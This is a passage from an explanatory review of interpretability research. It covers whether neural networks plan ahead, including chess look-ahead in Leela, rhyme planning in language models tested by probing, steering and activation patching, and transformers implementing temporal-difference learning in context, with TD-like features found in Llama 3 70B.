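When the network clearly preferred one move, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The difference shows that the network processes candidate moves largely separately, but recognising separate patterns for each move could produce the same result, especially since the policy output scores each move from its start and end squares.

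The replacement layers also introduce errors, which are up to about 30% of the size of the original outputs. Many features for simple facts, such as the location of an enemy knight, match their descriptions exactly, but some features for complex tactics match them only about 65–75% of the time.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

Jenner, Cruz, Sandmann, Lin and their colleagues all find that Leela stores much of the information about a move on the squares involved and uses attention to bring it together. In late layers, this information converges on the squares of the move the network is about to make. Their studies used different methods and covered two versions of the network.

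The two studies differ more on how much look-ahead matters. Jenner and colleagues called representations of future moves crucial to the output in some positions, while Sandmann and colleagues showed that the network can have such representations and still reject the move they support. Part of the difference comes from the choice of puzzles, since Jenner and colleagues kept only those the network solved and Sandmann and colleagues studied those it forgot. With the same basic filters, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, so the failures are a substantial minority.

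Cruz finds that the network processes several moves at once, as do Lin and colleagues, but neither study shows that it compares the moves' outcomes before producing its final scores. Evaluation is again the hardest part of planning to establish, under the definition that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban. The rook-defence experiment shows that one possible reply can count against a move, but nobody has yet traced Leela abandoning a longer line, as researchers have traced a Sokoban network abandoning blocked routes.

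## Do language models choose a later word before they write towards it?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, adds one of them to the text, then repeats. Researchers disagree about whether the information chess-playing networks hold about later moves amounts to looking ahead. Rhyming couplets offer a cleaner test of the same question for language models, because the first line sets the sound the second must end on, and the words before that ending have to lead up to it.

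### Why prepare for later words at all?

Training scores a model on how well it predicts each next token, so preparing for later tokens might seem to bring no benefit. But the optimiser works on the sum of the errors at all positions in the text,

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

and a transformer's later positions can use attention to read what it computed at earlier ones. Suppose a change in the weights makes the model compute something at position 3 that is useless there but helps at position 9. The change lowers ℓ₉, so training can favour it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called this pre-caching. Their rival explanation was "breadcrumbs": information that helps predict the next token often happens to help with later ones too.

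To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. Later positions in these models could still read earlier ones, but training did not adjust the computation at one position to reduce errors at later positions. They first tried this on an artificial task that requires preparation. The network received a random number at each position and sometimes had to output a sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. This is easy if the network computes each sine as the number arrives, but very hard if it must compute all ten at once. In one version, the error was 0.003 after normal training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

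On ordinary text, myopic training raised GPT-2's average error only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that could not read earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs, although pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs account in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Features with an immediate use contributed more to predicting tokens a few places ahead than pre-cached features did.

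A researcher may be able to read upcoming words from a model that did nothing specifically to prepare them. This doesn't rule out planning, because a planned word can be useful straight away. A poet who means to end a line on "rabbit" will choose the earlier words to suit it, so guessing the ending helps a model predict the next word, and myopic training would reward that guess too.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

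In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end.

They built an attribution graph using features from a cross-layer transcoder and traced it back from "rabbit". An important group of features was active at the newline token before the second line. Features at "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which in turn activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". All this happened before the model had written any of the second line.

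The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in the original model and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the prediction for the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens.

The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model instead wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

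In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues show ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal more than the word. The injected words in their examples don't rhyme with the first line, so the experiment shows that the model will write towards a word the researchers chose, but not how often it chooses one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may not have planned.

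### Forward and backward planning

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat this experiment because the model and its transcoder are private. Two studies in early 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Both divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, or a property of it such as its sound, and this representation causes the word to appear. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word.

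Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They used ten families of rhymes, such as words that rhyme with "light". To steer a model from one family to another, they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for new family − average for old family)

where each average is over the activations at one token near the end of the first line. They then added the vector at that token while the model read a new poem. Most models ended the second line in the new family about as often as they normally found a correct rhyme. The exceptions were models that rhymed poorly anyway.

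In a separate example, Gemma 2 9B (9 billion weights) followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words like "rain", it tended to end the line with "sun and rain" instead, so the wording before the rhyme changed as well.

The test for backward planning removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Nothing in the shortened text calls for a rhyme, but if the line leads up to its original ending, the model should still pick a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. All the models did, and steered lines led to their new rhymes about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.

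The result shows that the words before a rhyme help produce it. It doesn't show how early the model chose the rhyme, since "sun and" is enough to make "rain" likely. A model that kept writing until a rhyming word happened to fit would also score above chance on this test.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard and reached a more sceptical conclusion about rhymes. They first tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on a task that requires looking only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14B model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always chose "a".

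A planned word can influence a model's choice of "an" before it. In transcoder circuits, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models chose by default.

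The circuits for couplets worked differently. Qwen3-14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of having planned the ending when it began the second line. Partway through that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The model then retrieved the sound of "stayed" and used it to choose "laid".

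Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the 14B model. This meets their condition for forward planning. The intervention also changed the words in between, but the new wording didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original. While the intervention was active, a model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either wording.

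Some circuits in the larger models contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". These features seem to prepare a short phrase rather than a whole line, and they appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### One couplet, two tests

A model may represent the rhyme at the line break without using that representation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore tested separately where they could decode the rhyme and where changing an activation changed the rhyme. One of the opening lines they used is "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", which a model might complete with "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

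The decoding test asks whether the model's activations at the line break already indicate "night". A linear probe takes the vector h at that position in one layer and calculates

probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

where W and b are learned numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. There is one probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ma and Rui trained such probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word that the model went on to write, and tested them on 200 more.

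A second probe was trained at the first word of the second line. If information about the ending simply built up as the model wrote, this probe should do at least as well as the one at the line break. Instead, the line-break probe was more accurate, by up to 38 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and by 11 in Gemma 3 1B. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the larger models showed a clear gap. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal found in couplets does not appear in all text.

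Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the model uses this information. They ran a second version of the prompt, in which the line ends in "fear" and could lead to "and hoped that someone would appear." They copied the activation at the line break from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and let the model finish the couplet. They left the word "fright" and its activations unchanged. The second line should rhyme with "fear" if the model gets the rhyme from the line break, and with "fright" if it gets the rhyme from the word itself.

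For comparison, they patched the activation at the word instead of the line break. They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
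| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break to choose its rhyme. In Llama 3 70B, a probe could also read the rhyme at the line break, but changing it there made almost no difference. A researcher who had only the probe results would have concluded that both models plan the rhyme at the line break.

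Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time showed the information moving from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word was effective in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to have one. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33.

Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which bring information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word had almost no effect. When they patched all five in a way that isolated this route, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

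### A strong effect that doesn't last

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran similar tests on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and found no sign of a plan at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced the activations at the break, in every layer, with those from a second poem that differed only in the last word before the break. The next line used the second poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to be chance.

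Injecting a feature for a particular word at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next token. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme did not reliably change. For example, the line "Around the beach he soon found out" begins with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme. If the feature represented a planned ending, its effect should last until the end of the line.

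*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that two small models had the same planning site as Claude, the line break. A correction in July 2026 withdrew that part of the claim. In those models, injecting a word was effective at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. A word injected there has a direct route to the output, so it can change the answer without any plan. Jacopin later injected random features as a control, and in 25 of 30 trials they too had their greatest effect on their own words at that position.

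### Why the verdicts differ

Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with 1 billion weights or more. Hanna and Ameisen find that it rarely extends several words ahead, even in models with 14 billion, and Ma and Rui find a causally active site at the line break in a single model. Their measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

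Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret an effect at the last word of a line. Changing the activation at "fright" might change a plan for the next line, or it might change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the next line, by attending to "fright", would show the same effect. Maar and colleagues count the effect as forward planning, while Ma and Rui describe these models as still relying on the rhyme word.

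An effect at the line break is better evidence, because a line break has no sound to rhyme with. But even there, a model might store only the sound "-ight" and choose the word later. Lindsey and colleagues identified two specific candidate words in Claude. Ma and Rui's patches show only that Gemma 3 27B uses information about the rhyme. Ma and Rui didn't test whether that information shapes the words between the line break and the rhyme.

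A model may store the rhyme at the last word of a line as well as at the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either one in Gemma 3 27B, the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed only when they blocked both. In Claude, the intervention worked only at the line break, but it used features found there, so it might have missed a record of the rhyme in another form at the last word.

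The two tests of backward planning also use different criteria. Maar and colleagues require only that a line favour its own rhyme more than chance. Hanna and Ameisen require a steered line to favour the new rhyme more than the original line does. They keep the steering on during this comparison, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. But when they turned it off and kept the first line, models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time even after the new wording, so the steered lines had evidently not committed the models to the new ending.

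Maar and colleagues found that steering shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models, including small ones. They had selected questions that small models could answer. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether models chose the right article without steering. A small model can have a weak tendency towards the right article and still get most of the "an" cases wrong.

Model size explains part of the pattern, since most measures of planning improve with size within a model family. But size can't explain why Gemma 2 9B responds at the line break and Llama 3 70B does not, and nobody has identified the difference in training or design that explains this.

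Results also depend on the strength and choice of intervention. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the injected features by seven, while Ma and Rui patched in activations at their natural strength. In one small model, Jacopin found that injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another feature for the same rhyme raised it 33,860-fold, though still to only 0.9%. Success rates from different steering experiments are therefore hard to compare.

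### From one word to many actions

A planned rhyme is a goal rather than a plan in the sense Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban, because it fixes one later word and leaves open the words that lead to it. In Claude, the goal helps select some of those words, as "rabbit" did with "like". Lindsey and colleagues found two candidate endings active at the same time, but they did not trace the model drafting a line for each and comparing the results. Writing a couplet is also less demanding than playing a game, because the model writes every word itself and doesn't need to predict how an environment will respond.

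The mechanisms also seem to be task-specific. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for most of the steering effect in four couplets, but the heads that transfer rhymes contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning piecemeal, for common tasks where it reduces their error enough. A circuit that prepares rhymes is therefore weak evidence for a general planner that could also organise a long series of actions.

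How far ahead a model holds information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes transformers trained on artificial problems. On text generated by a formal grammar, their internal computation contained information mainly about the next few tokens. On longer path-finding problems, it also contained a good deal of information about later steps.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They collected 2,000 stories from four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights and marked the main events in each. They labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Probes could predict the types of at least the next four events more accurately than guesses based on how common each type was.

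A careful reader can also guess what is coming in a story, so a probe that predicts later events from a model's activations does not necessarily show that the model has a hidden outline of the plot. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the story so far, without access to the activations. The probes reliably beat these predictors only at predicting the next event. Steering with a probe's direction changed the share of social events in stories by OLMo, one of the four models. A pilot test of steering in Gemma failed, even though the probe predicted the next event about as well there.

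Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning over many words might be rare. During ordinary training on text, a model always continues from the words a person wrote. If it would have chosen "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this. Maar and colleagues found that models further trained to follow instructions scored higher on planning than the original versions, but the further-trained models were also better at rhyming in general.

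## Can a network assign credit while its weights stay fixed?

An agent with fixed weights can still improve if its memory or the text it is reading contains its past actions and rewards. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. An agent that improves this way must be using the rewards somehow, but it may only be identifying which of several familiar tasks it faces, without tracing any reward back to the steps that led to it.

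### A second learning rule in the activations

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that training by reward can create a second, faster learning rule inside a recurrent network. They suggested that the same happens in the brain, where dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly through its own activity. For the second rule to emerge, the network needs a memory and a long series of related tasks, so that becoming good at learning new ones earns more reward.

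Part of their evidence is the slot-machine experiment described earlier, in which the network learned a rule adapted to its training. When the two machines' chances of paying always added up to 1, a good left machine meant a bad right one, and a network trained on such pairs found the better machine sooner.

In another simulation, the machines' chances of paying out alternated between stable and changeable periods. The network adjusted its choices faster in the changeable periods, as people do, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the rewards were. The acquired rule's effective learning rate, meaning how far one new result shifted the network's choices, was orders of magnitude larger than the learning rate of 0.00005 used to train the weights.

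A post on the work, also called *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, describes a more abstract rule. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow repeatedly showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which earned food, and shuffled their positions each time. After practicing on many pairs, the monkeys learned to guess once and then choose the object that earned food, wherever it was. A network trained on a similar game behaved much the same way with images it had never seen.

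Later experiments on animals support the division into slow and fast learning. According to *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, mice needed synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, to improve their strategy over many sessions. Once they were experts, they could adjust their choices from trial to trial without such change, a condition roughly comparable to freezing a network's weights.

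In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) argue instead that the activations of such networks hold a belief state, an estimate of how likely each possible task is. On this view, training has already taught the network how to act in every task, and the network uses the first rewards to identify the current one.

To test this, the researchers trained a comparison agent whose memory they erased after every episode. From the second episode on, they told it which task it faced. In one game, one of two slot machines always paid 1 and the other never paid. Both this agent and a normal one guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly, averaging 9.5 out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both agents searched during the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the second.

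Each of these games had only two versions, so one episode could reveal everything there was to learn. The results show that a belief about the task suffices in such simple cases. When slot machines can pay at any rate, a belief about the rates is almost the same as an estimate of each machine's value. The belief account still helps explain some failures. Alver and Precup cite an experiment by Houthooft and colleagues in which an agent trained to make a simulated ant run forwards could not adapt to running backwards.

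Slot machines also pay out immediately, so success with them doesn't show that a network can pass credit back over several steps. Testing that ability requires a task with delayed rewards.

### How a transformer can run TD learning

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with fixed weights can pass credit back through temporal difference (TD) learning. The network reads a record of an agent's steps and estimates the value of a chosen state. Each layer performs one round of TD(0), the basic one-step form of TD learning, on the whole record.

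The record is a table of numbers called the prompt matrix. Each column describes one past step, and a final column, the query, holds the state whose value the network should estimate. Take the earlier chain, in which an agent passes through A, B and C and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. With γ = 0.9, the matrix for estimating the value of B is:

| | Step from A | Step from B | Step from C | Query |
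|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | C | B |
| Next state, discounted | 0.9 × B | 0.9 × C | 0 | 0 |
| Last row | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here A stands for the list (1, 0, 0), B for (0, 1, 0) and C for (0, 0, 1). The last row initially holds the rewards.

The network uses linear attention, which omits the step that normally turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1. If Z is the matrix and n the number of past steps, each layer computes

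Z_next = Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

The product ZᵀQZ compares every pair of columns. M stops the columns from reading the query, and P allows the layer to change only the last row. P and Q are the layer's weights. With the weights that Wang, Blaser and colleagues chose, the entry y in the last row of column j changes as follows:

y_j ← y_j − (α/n) Σ_i y_i φ(s_i) · [φ(s_j) − γφ(s′_j)]

The sum runs over the past steps, φ(s) is the list of numbers describing state s, and α sets the step size. In the chain, φ(s_i) · φ(s_j) is 1 if s_i and s_j are the same state and 0 otherwise. Each column therefore subtracts a share of the entries for steps that began in its own state and adds a discounted share of the entries for steps that began in its next state.

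Let α = 1.5, so that α/n = 0.5. In the first layer, the column for the step from B reads the entry of 1 in the column for the step from C and adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 to its own entry. The column for the step from C subtracts half of its own entry, leaving 0.5. The query column for B reads the entries for steps that began in B, but these are still 0, so its own entry doesn't change.

In the second layer, the entry for the step from B is 0.45. The query column subtracts half of that and reaches −0.225. The network reverses the sign at the end, so it outputs 0.225 as the value of B. Using A or C as the query gives the other values in the table below.

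| | Entry, step from A | Entry, step from B | Entry, step from C | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

The values after the two layers are the same as those the ordinary TD learner had after its first two episodes on this chain. The entries for the past steps are TD errors. Each starts as the reward and then changes as the value estimates are updated, so anyone inspecting this network would know where to find the TD error for every step.

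The same holds for any set of features. If the value estimate is w · φ(s), where w is a list of numbers that starts at zero, each layer has the effect of

w ← w + (α/n) Σ_j δ_j φ(s_j)

where δ_j is the TD error of step j. The network never writes w down. Only its effects appear, in the last row.

Credit moves back one state per layer, much as the path-finding transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied climbed one level of its tree per layer. With two layers, the value of A stays at 0 however often the record repeats the chain. An ordinary TD learner would eventually move that value from 0 with more episodes, but this network needs a third layer. A longer record does help in tasks with an element of chance, because it shows more accurately what usually happens. In 300 random tasks, the average error of a 15-layer version fell as the record grew.

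### Does training find this solution?

Wang, Blaser and colleagues also trained three-layer networks from random starting weights on 4,000 randomly generated chains of states. All three layers shared the same P and Q, and training could change every entry of both. The only training objective was to make the value estimates more accurate.

Averaged over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones, apart from their overall scale. The same architecture can also run other learning rules, including a relative of TD learning called the residual gradient method, but training didn't produce it. The researchers reached the same overall conclusion with networks that use ordinary attention and with tasks based on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart.

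In-context TD learning appeared only when both the transition probabilities and the features of the states varied across tasks. This makes sense because a network trained on the same states in every task can store facts about them in its weights.

Existing theory only partly explains why training produces weights that implement TD learning. For a single layer, Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that once the weights enter a certain family that includes these, the average training update keeps them in it. They did not prove that training always reaches this family.

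Even a complete proof for the small network would not establish what happens in a language model. The small network estimates values but never chooses actions. Its input already pairs each state with the next state and the reward, and already applies the discount, so the network doesn't have to do these steps. It was also trained with a form of TD learning, which may have made a TD solution easier to reach. Finally, its input columns can attend to both earlier and later columns. In the example, the step from B used information from the later step from C. Most language models can attend only to earlier text, so they would have to do this computation at later positions.

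### A TD-like feature in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues extended the search to a large language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025; first version 2024). They studied Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, or blocks, and was trained to predict text.

The main test was a game with two steps. Llama first chose left or right, which earned no points but led to a state called "apple" or "orange". It then chose left or right again and received points that depended on both choices. The prompt contained a record of every earlier episode. To choose well on the first step, a player has to credit that choice for points that arrive one step later.

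Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random moves in the first seven episodes. It scored well above chance and often found the best route. A smaller Llama, with 8 billion weights, scored roughly at chance.

Demircan and colleagues then asked which simple learner best predicted the large model's choices. The main candidate was Q-learning, a form of TD learning for action values. Its TD error is

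δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. A "myopic" rival had γ = 0, so it considered only immediate rewards and could never learn which first move was better. A third learner just repeated its most frequent past actions. The researchers scored each one by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the learner gives higher probabilities to the choices Llama actually made.

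| Learner | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Myopic | 2,864 |
| Repetition | 5,745 |

Q-learning predicted Llama's choices only about 5% better than the myopic learner did, but over 100 games this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). A reviewer suggested a simpler alternative that favours the actions taken in the highest-scoring episode so far. Q-learning also predicted Llama's choices better than this alternative.

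To find a matching signal inside Llama, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each block. They recorded activations at the word "pick", just before each choice. In some games, they changed the rewards or the effects of the first move halfway through, because a sudden change should produce large TD errors. The best match was a feature in block 34, whose activation correlated with the Q-learner's TD error at 0.58. In plots of individual games, both signals jumped at similar moments.

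A correlation of 0.58 means the TD error accounts for about a third of the variation in the feature (0.58² = 0.34). This correlation may somewhat overstate the match, because the feature was the best of those from all 80 blocks, and the researchers chose to average the Q-learner's error over the last four transitions partly because that setting fitted the representations well.

Switching the feature off is a stronger test. Before each choice, Demircan and colleagues replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with this feature set to zero. Llama's scores fell significantly and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in that block did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning, so errors in the reconstruction can't explain the change. When they multiplied the TD-like feature by −10, features in later blocks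 matched action values and TD errors less well.

Llama therefore seems to use the feature. The control was imperfect because the researchers chose it for its low correlation rather than for being equally active, and removing a less active feature would probably do less harm.

### Reward, surprise or TD error?

A large TD error often coincides with an unusual reward or an unexpected event. A feature that tracks only rewards or only surprise could therefore resemble a TD error without helping to assign credit.

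The games that changed halfway are evidence against the reward explanation. When Llama's first move suddenly led to a different state, the feature jumped even though the move still earned no points. A signal that tracked only immediate rewards would not have reacted. But surprise alone could also have caused these jumps.

A second task tested the role of rewards more directly. Fifty Q-learning agents learned to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid. Llama read each agent's record and predicted its next moves. The agents received 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for any other move. When Demircan and colleagues replaced these points with random ones but kept the moves the same, Llama's predictions got worse. Llama was therefore using the rewards as well as copying sequences of moves.

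In this task, most blocks had features that correlated more strongly with the Q-learner's TD error than with a myopic learner's error, although the myopic correlations were also high. Switching off four features from different blocks, each correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or higher, made Llama's predictions much worse, while switching off control features had little effect.

On the small grid, the learner that looked up the best past episode made nearly the same predictions as Llama. Demircan and colleagues therefore moved to a 7-by-7 grid and changed the starting position every time. The look-up learner fell to about chance, but Llama still learned to predict the agents' moves, so it was evidently doing more than repeating a successful episode.

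### Learning a map without rewards

The clearest test of surprise used no rewards. Llama read 401 words produced by a random walk on a graph of 15 nodes, each named with an arbitrary word such as "cake" or "horse" and linked to four others. The nodes formed three groups of five, with a few links between groups. Llama predicted the next word correctly 24.3% of the time, close to the maximum of 25%, since each node had four equally likely successors.

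TD learning can also build a map from such a sequence. This map is the successor representation, the table of expected visits described earlier. On the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, the row for A in this table, M, is (1, 0.9, 0.81), because the agent is in A now, will be in B after one step and in C after two. Multiplying this row by the rewards (0, 0, 1) again gives A a value of 0.81.

The learning rule is almost the same as the one for values:

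δ = 1(s) + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

Here 1(s) is a list with a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else, and M(s, ·) is the row of M for state s. A visit takes the place of a reward. The error is a list of numbers, one for each state the agent might visit later.

The rival explanation was that Llama only counts how often one word follows another. It would then store a table of transition probabilities, and its error signal would be surprise, which is high when an improbable word appears. Demircan and colleagues looked for the features that best matched the transition probabilities and those that best matched surprise.

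| Signal | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition probabilities | 0.49 |
| TD error for the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise | 0.18 |

The gap between the two error signals is large, so surprise is a poor explanation of the features found in this task. The gap between the two tables is weaker evidence about how Llama learns, because a model could build something like a successor representation without any TD errors by counting transitions and then combining them over several steps.

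Switching off the best-matching TD feature, in block 64, reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the three groups in the next block's activations. Random guessing among the 15 nodes would score under 7%, so Llama kept most of its ability to predict.

Each task had its own autoencoders, so the surprise test provides no direct evidence about the feature in block 34. One way to test that feature would be to compare its responses to good and bad surprises. A TD error rises when outcomes are better than expected and falls when they are worse, whereas surprise rises in both cases.

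### Do other models have such features?

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B. In the grid and graph tasks, both models behaved much like Llama and had similar features. The repeated analyses covered behaviour and correlations, but not the effects of switching the features off.

In the two-step game, neither model played as well as Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well than Llama's. Yet their features still correlated highly with the Q-learner's values and TD errors. A model that makes poor use of past rewards can therefore still contain a feature that resembles a TD error, so there is good reason to give the switching-off tests more weight than the correlations.

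Demircan and colleagues say they don't know which circuits produce these features, so they haven't shown that the feature in block 34 computes a TD error. The proof by Wang, Blaser and colleagues doesn't fill this gap because every layer in their construction recalculates the errors for the whole record, while the Q-learner fitted to Llama updates its values as the game proceeds. TD errors would therefore appear in different places under the two accounts.

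### Storing results in memory tokens

A transformer can also learn from past rewards by methods that don't resemble TD learning. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer on navigation problems. The transformer read a record of exploration in a new environment, with one memory token per step containing the state, action, next state and reward. It then received a query token with its current state and had to choose the best action.

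The network learned from examples of the best action, not from rewards. The problems were 5-by-5 grids and branching mazes, and the states in each new environment had unfamiliar random codes. On the grids, the network came close to its best performance once the record contained a single visit to the goal. Q-learning agents trained on the same records did worse. When the record showed only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

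Fang and Rajan first looked for the values a model-free learner would need. In the grids, a linear probe could decode the value of the current state, but it worked better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of moves, which suggests that the probe was decoding geometry. In the mazes, the probe could decode values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, so these values could not guide the network from further away.

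Fang and Rajan then looked for planning. The network's choice depended mainly on memory tokens near its position and the goal. It still chose correctly when they prevented the query token from attending to the states in between. A planner that worked out a route when asked to act would need information about those states.

On the grids, the network seems to work out roughly which direction the goal is in and move that way. Its layers gradually arrange the states into a map, and by the second layer a probe can read both the current position and the angle to the goal. Blocking attention to memory tokens near the current position or the goal hurt performance in the second layer but not in the others, so the network probably compares the two positions there.

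The same shortcut might help explain Llama's success on the grid. The prompt gave Llama the coordinates of every position and the goal never moved, so a model that had found the goal could head towards it from any starting point. Its distance from the goal would also correlate with the Q-learner's values. The control with the look-up learner doesn't rule this out.

The mazes required something closer to credit assignment. Each had 127 positions in seven levels, and the best move was nearly always to go back towards the root. The agent had to choose between a left and right branch only at the six positions on the way from the root to the reward. Fang and Rajan found that the memory tokens encoded whether their step lay on this path. The network could choose correctly when the query token in the final layer attended only to memory tokens that involved the current position. It chose less well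 when the query token could attend only to tokens off the path.

The tag became readable in earlier layers for tokens near the reward and those furthest from it, and in later layers for those in between. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network links steps together, starting from the reward, and stores the result in the memory tokens before it has to act. Like a value, the tag marks which steps lead to the reward, but it doesn't record how much reward to expect.

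Fang and Rajan describe this strategy as neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. However, their tests for planning examine what the network retrieves when it chooses an action. If the network has already linked the steps from the root to the reward while processing the record, it doesn't need to retrieve them again. The results are therefore evidence that the network doesn't plan a route at the moment of choice, but they don't show whether it works one out beforehand.

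This network and the one built by Wang, Blaser and colleagues may have learned different methods because they were trained to produce different outputs. This network was trained to output the best action, so it could ignore values if a direction or a tag was enough. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained theirs to output values. Llama was trained to predict text, so we can't infer its method from either small network.

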